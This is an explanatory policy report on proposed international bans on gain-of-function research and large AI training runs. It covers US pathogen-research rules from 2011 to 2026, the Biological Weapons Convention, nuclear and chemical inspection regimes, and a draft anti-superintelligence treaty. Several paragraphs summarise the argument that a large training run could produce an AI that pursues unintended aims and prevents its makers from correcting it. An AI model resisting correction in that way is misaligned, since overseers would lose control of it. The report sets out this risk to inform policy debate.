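# International bans on gain-of-function research and large AI training runs, and how they would be enforced

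## What the two bans would forbid and what enforcing a ban involves

Gain-of-function research is laboratory work that gives an organism new or stronger properties. In policy debates the term usually means experiments that could make a pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease or escape immunity or treatment. A training run is the computation that sets or changes the parameters of an AI model. Some governments and researchers want to outlaw the riskiest part of one or the other worldwide, but no treaty in force contains either ban. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) encourages a global end to "dangerous" gain-of-function research, whoever funds it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published a draft treaty against superintelligence,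 meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all mental tasks. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

### Gain-of-function research

The term "gain-of-function" entered public debate in 2011 because of two experiments on H5N1, a bird flu virus. People sometimes catch H5N1 from poultry but rarely from each other. In the early 2000s, it killed an estimated 60% of the people who fell ill. The experimenters altered the virus until it could travel through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble ours. Their papers, published in 2012, identified kinds of mutation that might let the wild virus spread through the air between people.

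Supporters want that knowledge for surveillance and vaccines. If health agencies know which mutations matter, they can look for them in farm samples and react before an outbreak grows. Vaccine makers can decide which strains to prepare for. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) quotes a virologist who describes the choice as either waiting for a new virus and then fighting it, or preparing defenses in advance.

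Experts disagree about whether the research has led to vaccines. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, interviewed eight experts for *High Risk Research* (2026). Seven thought the research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but the eight split evenly on whether it had led to vaccines or treatments. One of the doubters argued that developers respond to threats they find in nature, and that a mutation made in a laboratory may never appear there. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that about 24% of the papers it identified on gain and loss of function related to vaccine development. That shows how close the field is to ordinary medical research, though a paper related to vaccine development does not necessarily lead to a vaccine.

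Critics fear that a laboratory worker could catch an enhanced virus and carry it home, that a thief could steal a sample, or that someone could follow the published method to make the virus. In 2001 researchers made a strain of mousepox that could overcome vaccination, which raised the worry that others could do the same with smallpox. Many critics also argue that safer methods, such as computer modelling, could provide much of the same benefit.

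GAO's literature review found no outbreak that had definitively come from this research. The origin of COVID-19 is disputed. One of the eight experts held that gain-of-function work caused the pandemic "beyond a reasonable doubt", while another considered both a laboratory accident and natural spillover plausible. The lack of confirmed accidents is weak reassurance because, as the Congressional Research Service points out, no single body collects reports of laboratory incidents.

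A ban also has to distinguish dangerous work from harmless work. Taken literally, "gain of function" covers any mutation that gives any organism a new ability, and few people want to forbid all of that. The 2026 US policy does this with a list of seven dangerous outcomes and a test of serious harm to society.

### Large training runs

Current AI models consist of parameters, numbers that determine what a model does with an input. The largest models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. In pre-training, the first and usually longest stage of training, a computer feeds the model enormous quantities of text and other data and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve its output. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the research by an international group of experts, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of AI chips. These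 are specialised processors, chiefly graphics processing units (GPUs) and tensor processing units (TPUs). Developers then refine the model by fine-tuning it on narrower data and by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Both also change the parameters, so Scher and colleagues count them as training runs in their legal definition. Otherwise a developer could keep a run outside the treaty by calling it fine-tuning.

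The size of a training run is usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations it uses, called floating-point operations (FLOP). Hardware capacity is the number of operations the hardware can perform per second, which the draft treaty expresses in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip, 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision.

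*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) estimates that the largest training runs of 2026 use roughly 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. One H100 running at its full speed of 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 9,600 years to do that much computation. A hundred thousand H100s would need 35 days, and longer in practice, because chips in a large cluster never all work at full speed. The draft treaty would forbid new runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a three-hundredth of the size of the largest 2026 runs. Its drafters think the limit is enforceable largely because AI chips are expensive and specialised and a frontier run needs thousands of them.

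Scher and colleagues argue that a large enough training run could produce an AI system that pursues aims its makers did not intend and is capable enough to stop them from correcting it. A model's behaviour emerges from training. Engineers do not write it line by line, and nobody can read a model's goals off its parameters or set them by hand. Larger runs have tended to produce more capable models. Since nobody knows how large a run would have to be to produce such a system, Scher and colleagues want a low limit set in advance.

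*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines such a loss of control as AI systems operating outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three conditions for AI to cause this by undermining its overseers. The system must have the necessary abilities, it must tend to use them against human control, and people must deploy it where it has the access to do harm. Each condition is open to dispute. A system's abilities are also less closely tied to the size of its training run than they were. The same report attributes most of the past decade's progress to larger training runs, but more of the recent gains to models that reason for longer before they answer.

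Experts disagree widely about how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for this probability, and the median answer among 1,321 respondents was 5% and the mean 16.2%, as reported in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is three times the median, which implies that a minority gave very high estimates. The survey is three years old, which is a long time in this field, but more recent work has not settled the question. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of the experiments so far, found that loss of control is "not implausible" but that the evidence for it is weak. The review attributes this weakness to immature tests and warns against reading the result as a sign of low risk.

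### Treaties, laws and force

A treaty binds the states that agree to it. A virologist in Rotterdam or a company in California is not a party, so in a treaty meant to change what people and companies do, each government normally promises the others that it will control everyone under its authority. In the draft AI treaty, each party agrees not to run forbidden training itself and "to not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to do so. To keep that promise, a state needs domestic law, with offences, penalties and investigators. The US policy on pathogens has no such law behind it. It works through federal funding, and according to its first footnote, stopping such research by all US entities would take further legislation.

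A treaty binds only the states that join it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons without breaking it. North Korea joined and later left. Members can still pressure outsiders by refusing them trade or technology, and this sometimes works. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention only in 2013, under international pressure after a nerve agent attack that killed hundreds (al-bab, *Syria's non-compliance over chemical weapons causes a dilemma*, 2020). Outsiders can also accept inspections without joining, as Taiwan does for the nuclear treaty under an agreement with the United States. Outsiders are a bigger problem for these two bans than for most treaties, because an escaped virus would spread beyond the country that made it, and advocates of an AI ban believe the harm from superintelligence would too.

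How a ban would work in practice comes down to four questions:

- What does it forbid? The answer may be a number, such as a limit in FLOP, or a description that someone has to interpret.
- Who checks? Verification is the means by which the parties to a treaty check that the others comply. It may rest on international inspectors or on national technical means, a state's own satellites, signals interception and other remote sensing.
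- What triggers action? A trigger is the finding or event that, under the rule, permits or requires the next step of enforcement. It could be a failed inspection, a vote, or one government's suspicion.
- Who acts, and with what powers?

A state can ultimately enforce a ban with its police or its armed forces. Police act on people within the state's borders. They get a warrant, search a building and seize equipment, and a court decides whether anyone goes to prison. The suspect has rights and usually cannot resist for long. Military enforcement targets another state, which may have its own army. No court can reliably order either side to stop, and international law allows the use of force only in narrow circumstances. Short of military force, states can use diplomacy, sanctions and export controls to put pressure on another government without attacking it.

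How a ban is enforced depends on who is hiding the violation. If a company hides a forbidden data centre from its own government, the local police can investigate. They will not help if the government itself is hiding it, so other states have to persuade, punish or attack that government.

### Two inspection systems

Proposals for new bans borrow heavily from the inspection systems for nuclear and chemical weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs the nuclear system, and its checks are called safeguards. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and sign a safeguards agreement with the agency. Each state then declares all its nuclear material and facilities, with design information. Inspectors compare the plant's records with the state's reports, measure the material, take environmental samples, and leave seals and cameras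 in place. The system is essentially a form of accounting that should show whether any uranium is missing.

Accountancy cannot reveal a plant that the state has not declared. On a routine visit, IAEA inspectors may go only to the points in a facility where nuclear material is expected to flow. In 1991 the agency uncovered a covert weapons programme in Iraq, a member of the treaty. In 1997 it adopted the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that extends inspectors' access to undeclared places. Inspectors must usually give 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting. The Arms Control Association describes the protocol as a shift from counting known material to building a full picture of a state's nuclear activities.

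The agency does not punish states itself. Its overview calls safeguards "the trigger that sets in motion other responses by the international community". If its board finds that a state has broken its agreement, it reports the state to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. A timeline from the US Department of Energy (2021) records such reports on Iraq in 1991 and North Korea in 1993. North Korea now has nuclear weapons, so a ban can fail even when the agency reports a violation.

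The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Members declare their stockpiles and relevant industrial plants, and inspectors visit regularly to check the declarations. If a member suspects a violation involving something these visits don't cover, it can request a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of a site in another member country. The draft AI treaty copies this procedure.

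Between 1997 and July 2025, no state requested a challenge inspection, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Governments have suspected violations but have preferred improvised missions, in Syria and several other countries. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) examined how a state might make a request after a gas attack killed about 43 people in the Syrian town of Douma in 2018, and called such a request uncharted territory. The OPCW remarks that the convention's drafters designed the formal procedure for a different political environment. It still trains for a challenge inspection, but in May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not yet named the point of entry where an inspection team should arrive.

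Syria also shows how long a false declaration can last. AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reported that in May 2026, nearly thirteen years after Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions there, including aerial bombs and rockets. The search had the backing of a new Syrian government, which had replaced the one that made the original declaration.

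## United States restrictions on gain-of-function research, 2011 to 2026

The American dispute began with H5N1 experiments by two teams, one led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, supported both. The US government could therefore influence even the Dutch work through its grants, and it has relied mainly on grants to restrict such research ever since.

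### The bird flu experiments and the fight over publication

Fouchier's team altered an H5N1 virus and then passed it from ferret to ferret, letting it adapt until it could infect animals in neighbouring cages through the air. Kawaoka's team put an H5N1 surface protein on a flu virus from the 2009 pandemic, and this hybrid also spread through the air. In each case a handful of mutations was enough. Some flu specialists had doubted that H5N1 could spread this way among mammals, and the experiments removed much of that doubt. Neither virus killed the ferrets that caught it through the air, a detail missing from the early headlines.

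In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts advising the US government, asked *Science* and *Nature* to print the conclusions of two flu papers without the methods, because its members feared that the full papers would serve as a recipe. According to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*, flu researchers agreed the next month to stop such work voluntarily, and the halt lasted until January 2013. Meanwhile a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication, partly to help surveillance in countries with infected poultry. In March 2012 the board read revised manuscripts and changed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The Dutch government required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before publishing. Both papers were published in full by June.

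The board could only advise, and the viruses already existed by the time it did. The next rules therefore applied earlier, when agencies decided what to fund. A policy of March 2012 made federal agencies review all the studies they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, as Akst reported in *Risky Research Review*. The list included no coronaviruses. A companion policy of September 2014 required scientists to alert their own institutions to possible misuse of research on the listed agents, according to The Scientist's *Dangerous Research Regs Released*.

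### The 2014 pause and the 2017 review panel

In 2014 workers at federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu samples, and the Food and Drug Administration found forgotten vials of smallpox in one of its laboratories on the NIH campus. That October the White House paused new funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease in mammals through the respiratory route. The pause exempted tests of naturally occurring viruses unless the tests were likely to enhance them, and an agency head could exempt work that was urgent for public health or national security. Francis Collins, then NIH director, said in 2017 that the pause had halted 21 projects and that NIH had since made exceptions for ten of them.

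In December 2017, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, replaced the pause with a review framework. A project could now receive funding once a panel of officials from across the department had weighed its risks and benefits. The panel considered only work likely to create an enhanced "potential pandemic pathogen", meaning one that could both spread uncontrollably among people and make them seriously ill. It reviewed only the projects that the funding agency chose to send.

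NIH sent the panel very few proposals, only three by the end of 2022. Britschgi (2025) wrote in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* that the panel let almost all the experiments it reviewed go ahead unmodified. Critics take the small number of proposals as a sign that NIH was deciding for itself which of its own grants deserved scrutiny, though it might mean that dangerous proposals are rare.

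Their main example is the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, where NIH money supported work on SARS-like bat coronaviruses both during the pause and afterwards. In one experiment, mice infected with an altered virus became sicker than those infected with the unaltered one. Lawrence Tabak, NIH's principal deputy director, wrote to Congress in October 2021 that NIH had read the research plan in advance and found that it fell outside the framework, because nobody had shown that those bat viruses infect people. He faulted the American grantee, EcoHealth Alliance, for not reporting the result promptly. NIH had therefore excused the project from review on a narrow reading of the rule, then learned late that the altered virus was more harmful to mice. Tabak also wrote that the viruses were too distantly related to SARS-CoV-2 to have become it, so the case does not settle where the pandemic came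 from.

In 2022 Boston University researchers set off another dispute by putting the spike protein of the Omicron variant onto the original strain of the COVID-19 virus. The hybrid killed 80% of the mice infected with it, compared with 100% for the original strain and none for Omicron. Whether the hybrid had gained function therefore depended on which of the two strains it was compared with. Genetic Literacy Project's *COVID research transparency* (2022) reports that NIH rebuked the university for not seeking permission. University officials replied that the rules did not apply because the experiment was not federally funded, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*.

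By then the biosecurity advisory board was drafting reforms. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported that one proposal was to also review work on pathogens with a low fatality rate, since COVID-19 had caused a global disaster despite being far less lethal than Ebola. In May 2024 the White House issued a new policy that extended special review to more studies but was narrower than a draft from the previous year, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Institutions that took any federal money for the life sciences were to apply similar oversight to their privately funded work, though Zimmer and Mueller (2024) noted that the government gained no direct power over that work. Funding agencies still chose which experiments went to the department for tougher scrutiny.

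### The 2025 executive order

The 2024 policy was never tested in practice, because President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect. The order broadened the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, moved to end federal funding for it in "countries of concern" such as China, and suspended it elsewhere until a permanent policy was ready. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had until 2 September to write that policy.

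NIH stopped considering new applications two days after the order. In June it told grant holders to review their own projects for dangerous work (*Implementation Update*, 2025). In July it suspended about 40 awards, roughly twice as many as the 2014 pause had stopped. Few of them resembled the experiments that had caused the alarm. Treatment Action Group, an HIV and tuberculosis advocacy organisation, counted at least 22 that concerned tuberculosis. In a letter to the White House, NIH flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) protested to NIH on behalf of 40 organisations, calling some of the suspended research essential to public health.

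Opponents of gain-of-function research were also unhappy with the list, because it included almost no virology. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University who has long campaigned against this research, told Britschgi that NIH's virology staff had "simply nullified the executive order" by leaving out dozens of dangerous projects in their own portfolios. OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduced NIH's account, in which staff at the agency's infectious disease institute identified the projects that might qualify, then cut the list to those they judged actually did. NIH's leadership ordered them to submit the full list. Ebright alleges sabotage, while NIH describes staff overstepping their role, but in both accounts the officials who managed the grants decided which ones the order would cover.

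The September deadline passed without a policy. By then, NIH had dismissed Bryce Nickels and Edward Hammond, two contractors who were advising it on the new rules. Nickels said the internal arguments had been about how much the public would see and whether parts of the government could bypass the process on national security grounds.

### What the July 2026 policy forbids

The White House approved the permanent policy on 20 July 2026 and released it on 28 July, nearly eleven months late. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director, Jay Bhattacharya, presented it as the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. The prohibition is on federal support. Under the U.S. government's definition, research with a biological agent is dangerous if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving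 at least one of seven outcomes:

- making the agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms, hypothetical cells built from mirror images of life's normal molecules
- disrupting a beneficial immune response to it, or making a vaccine less effective
- making it resist treatments or preventive measures useful in medicine or farming, or helping it escape detection
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse
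- changing which species or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", meaning substantial harms to public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. The policy's example is an outbreak that sends so many people to hospital that the health system stops working properly.

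Most of the difficulty is in applying this requirement, because the seven outcomes alone would cover a great deal of harmless work. Vaccine makers have long weakened viruses by growing them in the cells of another species, which changes what the viruses infect. Antiviral drug companies deliberately look for resistant mutants in the laboratory because regulators want to know how easily resistance arises. Whether such work is forbidden depends on how bad the consequences could be, and the policy sets no numerical threshold. A footnote adds that reviewers should weigh a project's possible contribution to medical countermeasures against the harm.

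Earlier rules had relied heavily on lists of named pathogens. The new definition applies to any microbe or biological toxin that can cause disease or other harm, including the coronaviruses that were once left out. The drawback is that scientists can no longer check a list to find out whether the rules cover their work.

A category below the ban, called "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that could lead to one of the seven outcomes and to serious consequences. Agencies may fund it after an outside review. Work meets the threshold if scientists in the relevant field would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", but not if they would think it technically possible but highly unlikely. Purely computational research, such as designing an agent in software, stays legal and fundable unless it involves a country or entity of concern. Nextgov's *White House’s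 new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that the White House will have a group of agencies monitor this computational research. A proposal to build an agent designed this way in a laboratory falls under the ordinary rules.

The policy also restricts "international research of concern", a category that depends more on where the research is done than on how dangerous it is. Agencies may not fund any life sciences research in a country of concern, or research elsewhere abroad by a person or institution of concern. Read literally, this bars funding even for a harmless study of crop genetics. In other countries with weak oversight, an agency may fund research that could threaten health or security only after assessing the threat and the institution's ability to control it. The policy does not apply to foreign laboratories that take no American money,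 and no international agreement binds them to a similar ban.

### Who classifies a project, and what happens if they get it wrong

Before applying for federal money, the principal investigator, the scientist who leads the project, must attest in writing whether the work meets either definition. If it might meet one, the investigator and an institutional review entity, a committee of at least five qualified members at the same institution, write an initial analysis of risks and benefits. A designated official at the institution then certifies that the application is truthful.

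The funding agency checks these attestations and looks for cases the institution missed. If it wants to fund potential dangerous gain-of-function research, it sends a fuller assessment and a plan for reducing the risk to a single review body for the whole government. The reviewers include specialists in biosafety, medicine, law enforcement and ethics, and they should answer within 90 days. In a declared emergency, or for work critical to national security, they can shorten the review to 30 days. The work still has to go through review in these cases, whereas Nickels had described officials arguing over a complete bypass.

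The review body is more independent than the 2017 panel, since it serves every agency and must publish an annual report. But the agencies set it up, and its recommendations do not bind them. Before the policy appeared, Britschgi pointed out that properly independent oversight, outside the department that pays for the research, would need an act of Congress.

Scientists must keep checking their results after they receive a grant. If the work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the investigator must stop immediately and tell the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. The agency can cancel funding over a failure to recognise and report such a result. It can also bar the scientist or institution from federal life sciences money for up to five years, which would be financially disastrous for a university with a large medical school.

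Grant agreements must also state that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. The term comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue recipients who knowingly lie to obtain federal money and recover three times its losses. Whistleblowers can also bring these suits and keep a share of the money recovered. A laboratory technician who knows that an attestation is false could therefore sue, even though the policy creates no new crime.

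### One proposal under the 2026 rules

Suppose a virologist at an American university wants to know whether a bird flu virus found in cattle could adapt to people. She applies for NIH funding to introduce mutations into the live virus and see which ones help it infect human cells. The experiment is meant to change which species the virus infects, which is one of the seven outcomes. A flu virus newly adapted to humans could clearly overwhelm hospitals if it escaped. She and her university's committee should conclude that this is dangerous gain-of-function research, which NIH cannot fund no matter how good the laboratory is.

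She redesigns the study around a weakened strain that does not make people ill. An accident would now do little damage, but the policy's list of possible consequences includes an "information hazard", and a published list of helpful mutations might show someone else which ones to put into the dangerous strain. Reviewers could disagree about whether the new version is harmless or forbidden, so she cautiously attests that it is potential dangerous gain-of-function research. The university certifies the application, NIH reviews the science favorably, and the file goes to the federal review body.

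Suppose the reviewers recommend funding on two conditions. She must stop if any mutant grows better in human cells than the strain she started with, and she must agree with NIH on how to handle sensitive results before she submits a paper. NIH accepts the recommendation and funds the project. If a mutant exceeds that growth limit eight months later, she stops work and notifies her university and NIH, within 24 hours if the result may meet the definition of dangerous research. They then decide whether the project can continue in another form.

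All of this follows from her own first answer. If she had attested that the study raised no concern, only the university's official and NIH's staff could have stopped the funding. The review body may audit up to 25% of these negative attestations each year, but the policy sets no minimum, so it could audit none. The threat of losing five years of funding should discourage lying, but it will do less about honest optimism, which is probably the more common problem among scientists who have spent years on a question and believe their laboratory is safe.

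The policy has a wider gap for privately funded research. If a foundation paid for the original live-virus experiment, the university would have to evaluate it and report it to its main federal funder once a year, because the university receives federal life sciences money. The policy strongly encourages the university to have procedures for stopping such work but does not itself forbid the experiment. A biotechnology company with no federal funding would not have to report it. The company is "strongly encouraged" to apply equivalent oversight, and failing to do so may count against it if it later seeks federal money. Separate federal regulations require private laboratories to register and secure certain listed pathogens, but they are not a general ban on enhancing them. An interagency group is to explore further rules or legislation for private research.

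### The objection that preparedness suffers

ASM (2026) said the day after the release that the policy "broadly defines several categories of research" whose loss would weaken the country's ability to deal with infectious diseases and future outbreaks. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, argued for investment in safer facilities and training instead of prohibition. But he welcomed the effort to hold foreign laboratories to American standards. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), the infection control consultant Brenna Doran asked what specific gap another committee was supposed to fill.

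The government argues that the research does not deliver what its supporters promise. "The conduct of this research does not protect us from pandemics", Bhattacharya said when Trump signed the 2025 order, adding that it might cause one by accident. The government also argues that the ban is narrower than its critics fear. In its summary of the policy, it says that it does not intend to impede basic or applied research and that essential medical products and countermeasures may still be developed.

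The 2017 panel saw almost nothing because NIH decided what to send it, which is a fairly good answer to Doran's question. ASM's worry about breadth is harder to dismiss. The assurance about medical products protects the final stage of development more clearly than earlier research on how a pathogen evades drugs or immunity, which can fall squarely within the seven outcomes. The first attempt to apply a broad definition, in July 2025, also heavily affected research on tuberculosis, for which doctors badly need new drugs. Even Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has pressed for stricter controls for more than a decade, thinks the 2026 rules could be anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

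Much depends on guidance from the funding agencies, but the policy gives them 180 days to issue it in one passage and 120 in another, which would mean either January 2027 or 17 November 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) adopts the shorter period and keeps all flagged projects paused until NIH's requirements and the review body are in place. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes with entries up to 16 November, was still advising institutions to watch for the guidance. By then, some of the paused projects had gone more than a year without a decision on whether they were dangerous.

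## The Biological Weapons Convention and proposals for a worldwide gain-of-function ban

The American rules apply to foreign laboratories only if they receive American funding, while the Biological Weapons Convention applies to all laboratories in nearly every country. The convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, and 189 states have joined it, according to the UN disarmament office's overview, *Biological Weapons Convention*. Israel never signed, and Egypt and Syria signed without ratifying. The convention bans biological weapons but permits nearly all gain-of-function research.

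### A ban that turns on purpose

Article I forbids members to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep microbes and toxins of kinds and in amounts that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". "Prophylactic" means preventing disease. The ban on microbes and toxins is therefore not absolute, as the International Committee of the Red Cross points out in *The Biological Weapons Convention*. A company may grow anthrax to make a vaccine, for example, but an army may not grow the same strain to fill bombs. The article also bans weapons and delivery equipment designed to use microbes or toxins for hostile purposes.

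The convention uses a test of purpose because a list of forbidden germs would have outlawed much of medicine and gone out of date as biologists learned to make new ones. The test covers even a virus designed on a computer fifty years later. But the convention sets no limit on how dangerous an organism may be and does not require anyone to weigh risks against benefits, so the medical aim of Fouchier's bird flu experiments was enough to make them lawful. Its list of forbidden acts also starts at development and leaves out research.

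The limit on amounts doesn't help much either, because an enhancement experiment needs only a few vials of agent. The limit works better against a weapons factory, whose managers would struggle to explain kilograms or tonnes of agent as medicine.

Governments can also disagree about what counts as protective. In September 2001 *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, and that the Pentagon planned to make a strain of anthrax that might defeat vaccines. American officials called both projects defensive, but some arms control specialists thought building the bomb model broke the treaty, because the ban on delivery equipment has no exception for defence.

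### What members can do about a suspected violation

The convention has no inspectors. Each member must ban biological weapons in its own territory, and members that suspect one another can hold consultations. Consultative meetings in 1997 and 2022 did not settle the accusations that prompted them. Cuba called the first after accusing the United States of spreading a crop pest from an aircraft, and Russia called the second after alleging that the United States was running weapons laboratories in Ukraine.

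Members also agreed in 1986 to exchange yearly declarations, known as confidence-building measures, about their high-containment laboratories, biodefence programmes, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks. Nobody audits the declarations, and many governments never send one. The 117 submitted in 2025 were a record, according to CBW Events' *Slow reading* (2025), one of analyst Richard Guthrie's daily reports from the convention's meetings.

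A member can also complain to the UN Security Council, which may order an investigation. Russia was the first to do so, in October 2022. Only Russia and China voted for its resolution on the Ukrainian laboratories, with three members against and ten abstaining. The accusation was part of a long disinformation campaign, so rejecting the resolution did little harm. But the United States could have vetoed an inquiry into itself even if Russia had won the nine votes it needed, and Russia could veto an inquiry into an honest complaint against Russia. The UN secretary-general has separate authority to investigate alleged attacks with biological weapons, but not a secret programme whose weapons have not yet been used.

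### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union helped to write the convention and, with Britain and the United States, became one of its three depositaries. In 1974, two years after signing, it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that made pharmaceuticals and secretly developed weapons. At its height the whole Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people. They prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war and bred bacteria that resisted antibiotics. Ken Alibek, who ran an anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan and rose to be Biopreparat's second in command, later said that the plant could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax in a wartime mobilisation.

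In April 1979 anthrax broke out in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. When the United States asked for an explanation, Soviet officials blamed infected meat. Several Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found that plausible. Meselson got permission to investigate in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. In *Science* in 1994 his team showed that on a single day most of the victims had been in a narrow strip of the city downwind of a military laboratory. Sheep and cows had died in villages farther out along the same line.

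Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the rest of the programme. Britain and the United States confronted Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and in January 1991 a joint team visited four of the sites. Their hosts argued over access and denied the allegations. At Vector, an institute in Siberia, a scientist let slip to the British inspector David Kelly that the staff were working with smallpox, though the only authorised Soviet stock was in Moscow. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992. The three countries then agreed to mutual visits, but the arrangement broke down within a few years because Russia would not open its military laboratories. The US State Department still assesses that Russia has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

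A member state had therefore broken the treaty on an industrial scale for most of two decades, and the other members found out through an accident and a defector. In CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Guthrie partly defends the convention, arguing that biological weapons never became as widespread as many people feared and that the treaty deserves some of the credit. That seems fair, since the Soviet leadership had to hide its programme and most governments apparently never wanted one. But a norm that most states follow willingly is little protection against a state that doesn't, and a single engineered pathogen could start a pandemic.

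Inspectors might not have caught Biopreparat either. It had real civilian products to show them, and the 1991 team knew where to look because Pasechnik had told them.

### Why a laboratory is hard to inspect

The most dangerous pathogens belong in laboratories at biosafety level 4, where staff work in sealed suits or cabinets. Revill (2023), in *Verifying the BWC*, a primer from the UN's disarmament research institute, cites a count of 51 such laboratories in operation, with 18 more planned or under construction. About half are smaller than a tennis court. At least 57 others operate at an enhanced version of level 3, the level at which Fouchier's team altered bird flu. Inspectors could visit all of these laboratories, but not every university and company with a freezer and an incubator. Someone willing to break a ban may also be willing to work in one of those places without high-level containment.

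Revill points out that the material accounting nuclear inspectors rely on is no use in biology. A scientist can hand over every flask on the inventory, keep back one vial and regrow the stock within days, whereas a missing kilogram of plutonium can't be regrown.

Equipment reveals little about a facility's purpose. Fermenters that grow anthrax for a weapon can also produce vaccines and food enzymes, and a laboratory that breeds more transmissible flu looks much like one that tests flu drugs. A Dutch paper from 1992 said that nobody should expect a weapons centre to be labelled as one.

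Evidence is also easy to destroy. A technician with bleach and a steam steriliser could do it in an afternoon, and under the chemical weapons treaty, more than four days can pass between a challenge inspection team's arrival in a country and its entry to the suspected site. Supporters of inspection point out that sequencing machines can now detect fragments of DNA that survive cleaning, which makes the inspectors' task easier than it was in the 1990s. But if a laboratory has permission to study flu, traces of flu would not show a violation. The inspectors would have to find the particular altered strain, then show that the staff had made it deliberately.

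Companies have a different objection, which is that inspections could expose trade secrets. A drug maker's production strain may be its most valuable secret, and a swab from a fermenter could reveal the strain's whole genome. Inspectors can protect these secrets by letting the company cover some equipment and by using tests that show only whether pathogens on an agreed list are present. But such a test may miss an engineered organism that isn't on the list.

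Iraq is the best evidence that inspection can work. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave UN inspectors extraordinary powers there. Iraq told them a plant called Al Hakam made animal feed. The inspectors traced import records and found that Iraq had bought nearly 40 tonnes of nutrient broth for growing bacteria, while its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. In July 1995 Iraq admitted it had made biological agents for weapons. After a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein defected the following month, Iraq conceded that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with these agents.

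The inspectors took four years, in a defeated country that had no right to refuse them entry. They also succeeded because a weapons plant consumes materials by the tonne. A gain-of-function experiment leaves much less evidence: notebooks, sequence files, an order for synthetic DNA and perhaps a purchase record for ferrets. Inspectors could use that evidence to trace the work at an honest institution that keeps records.

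### The protocol that failed in 2001

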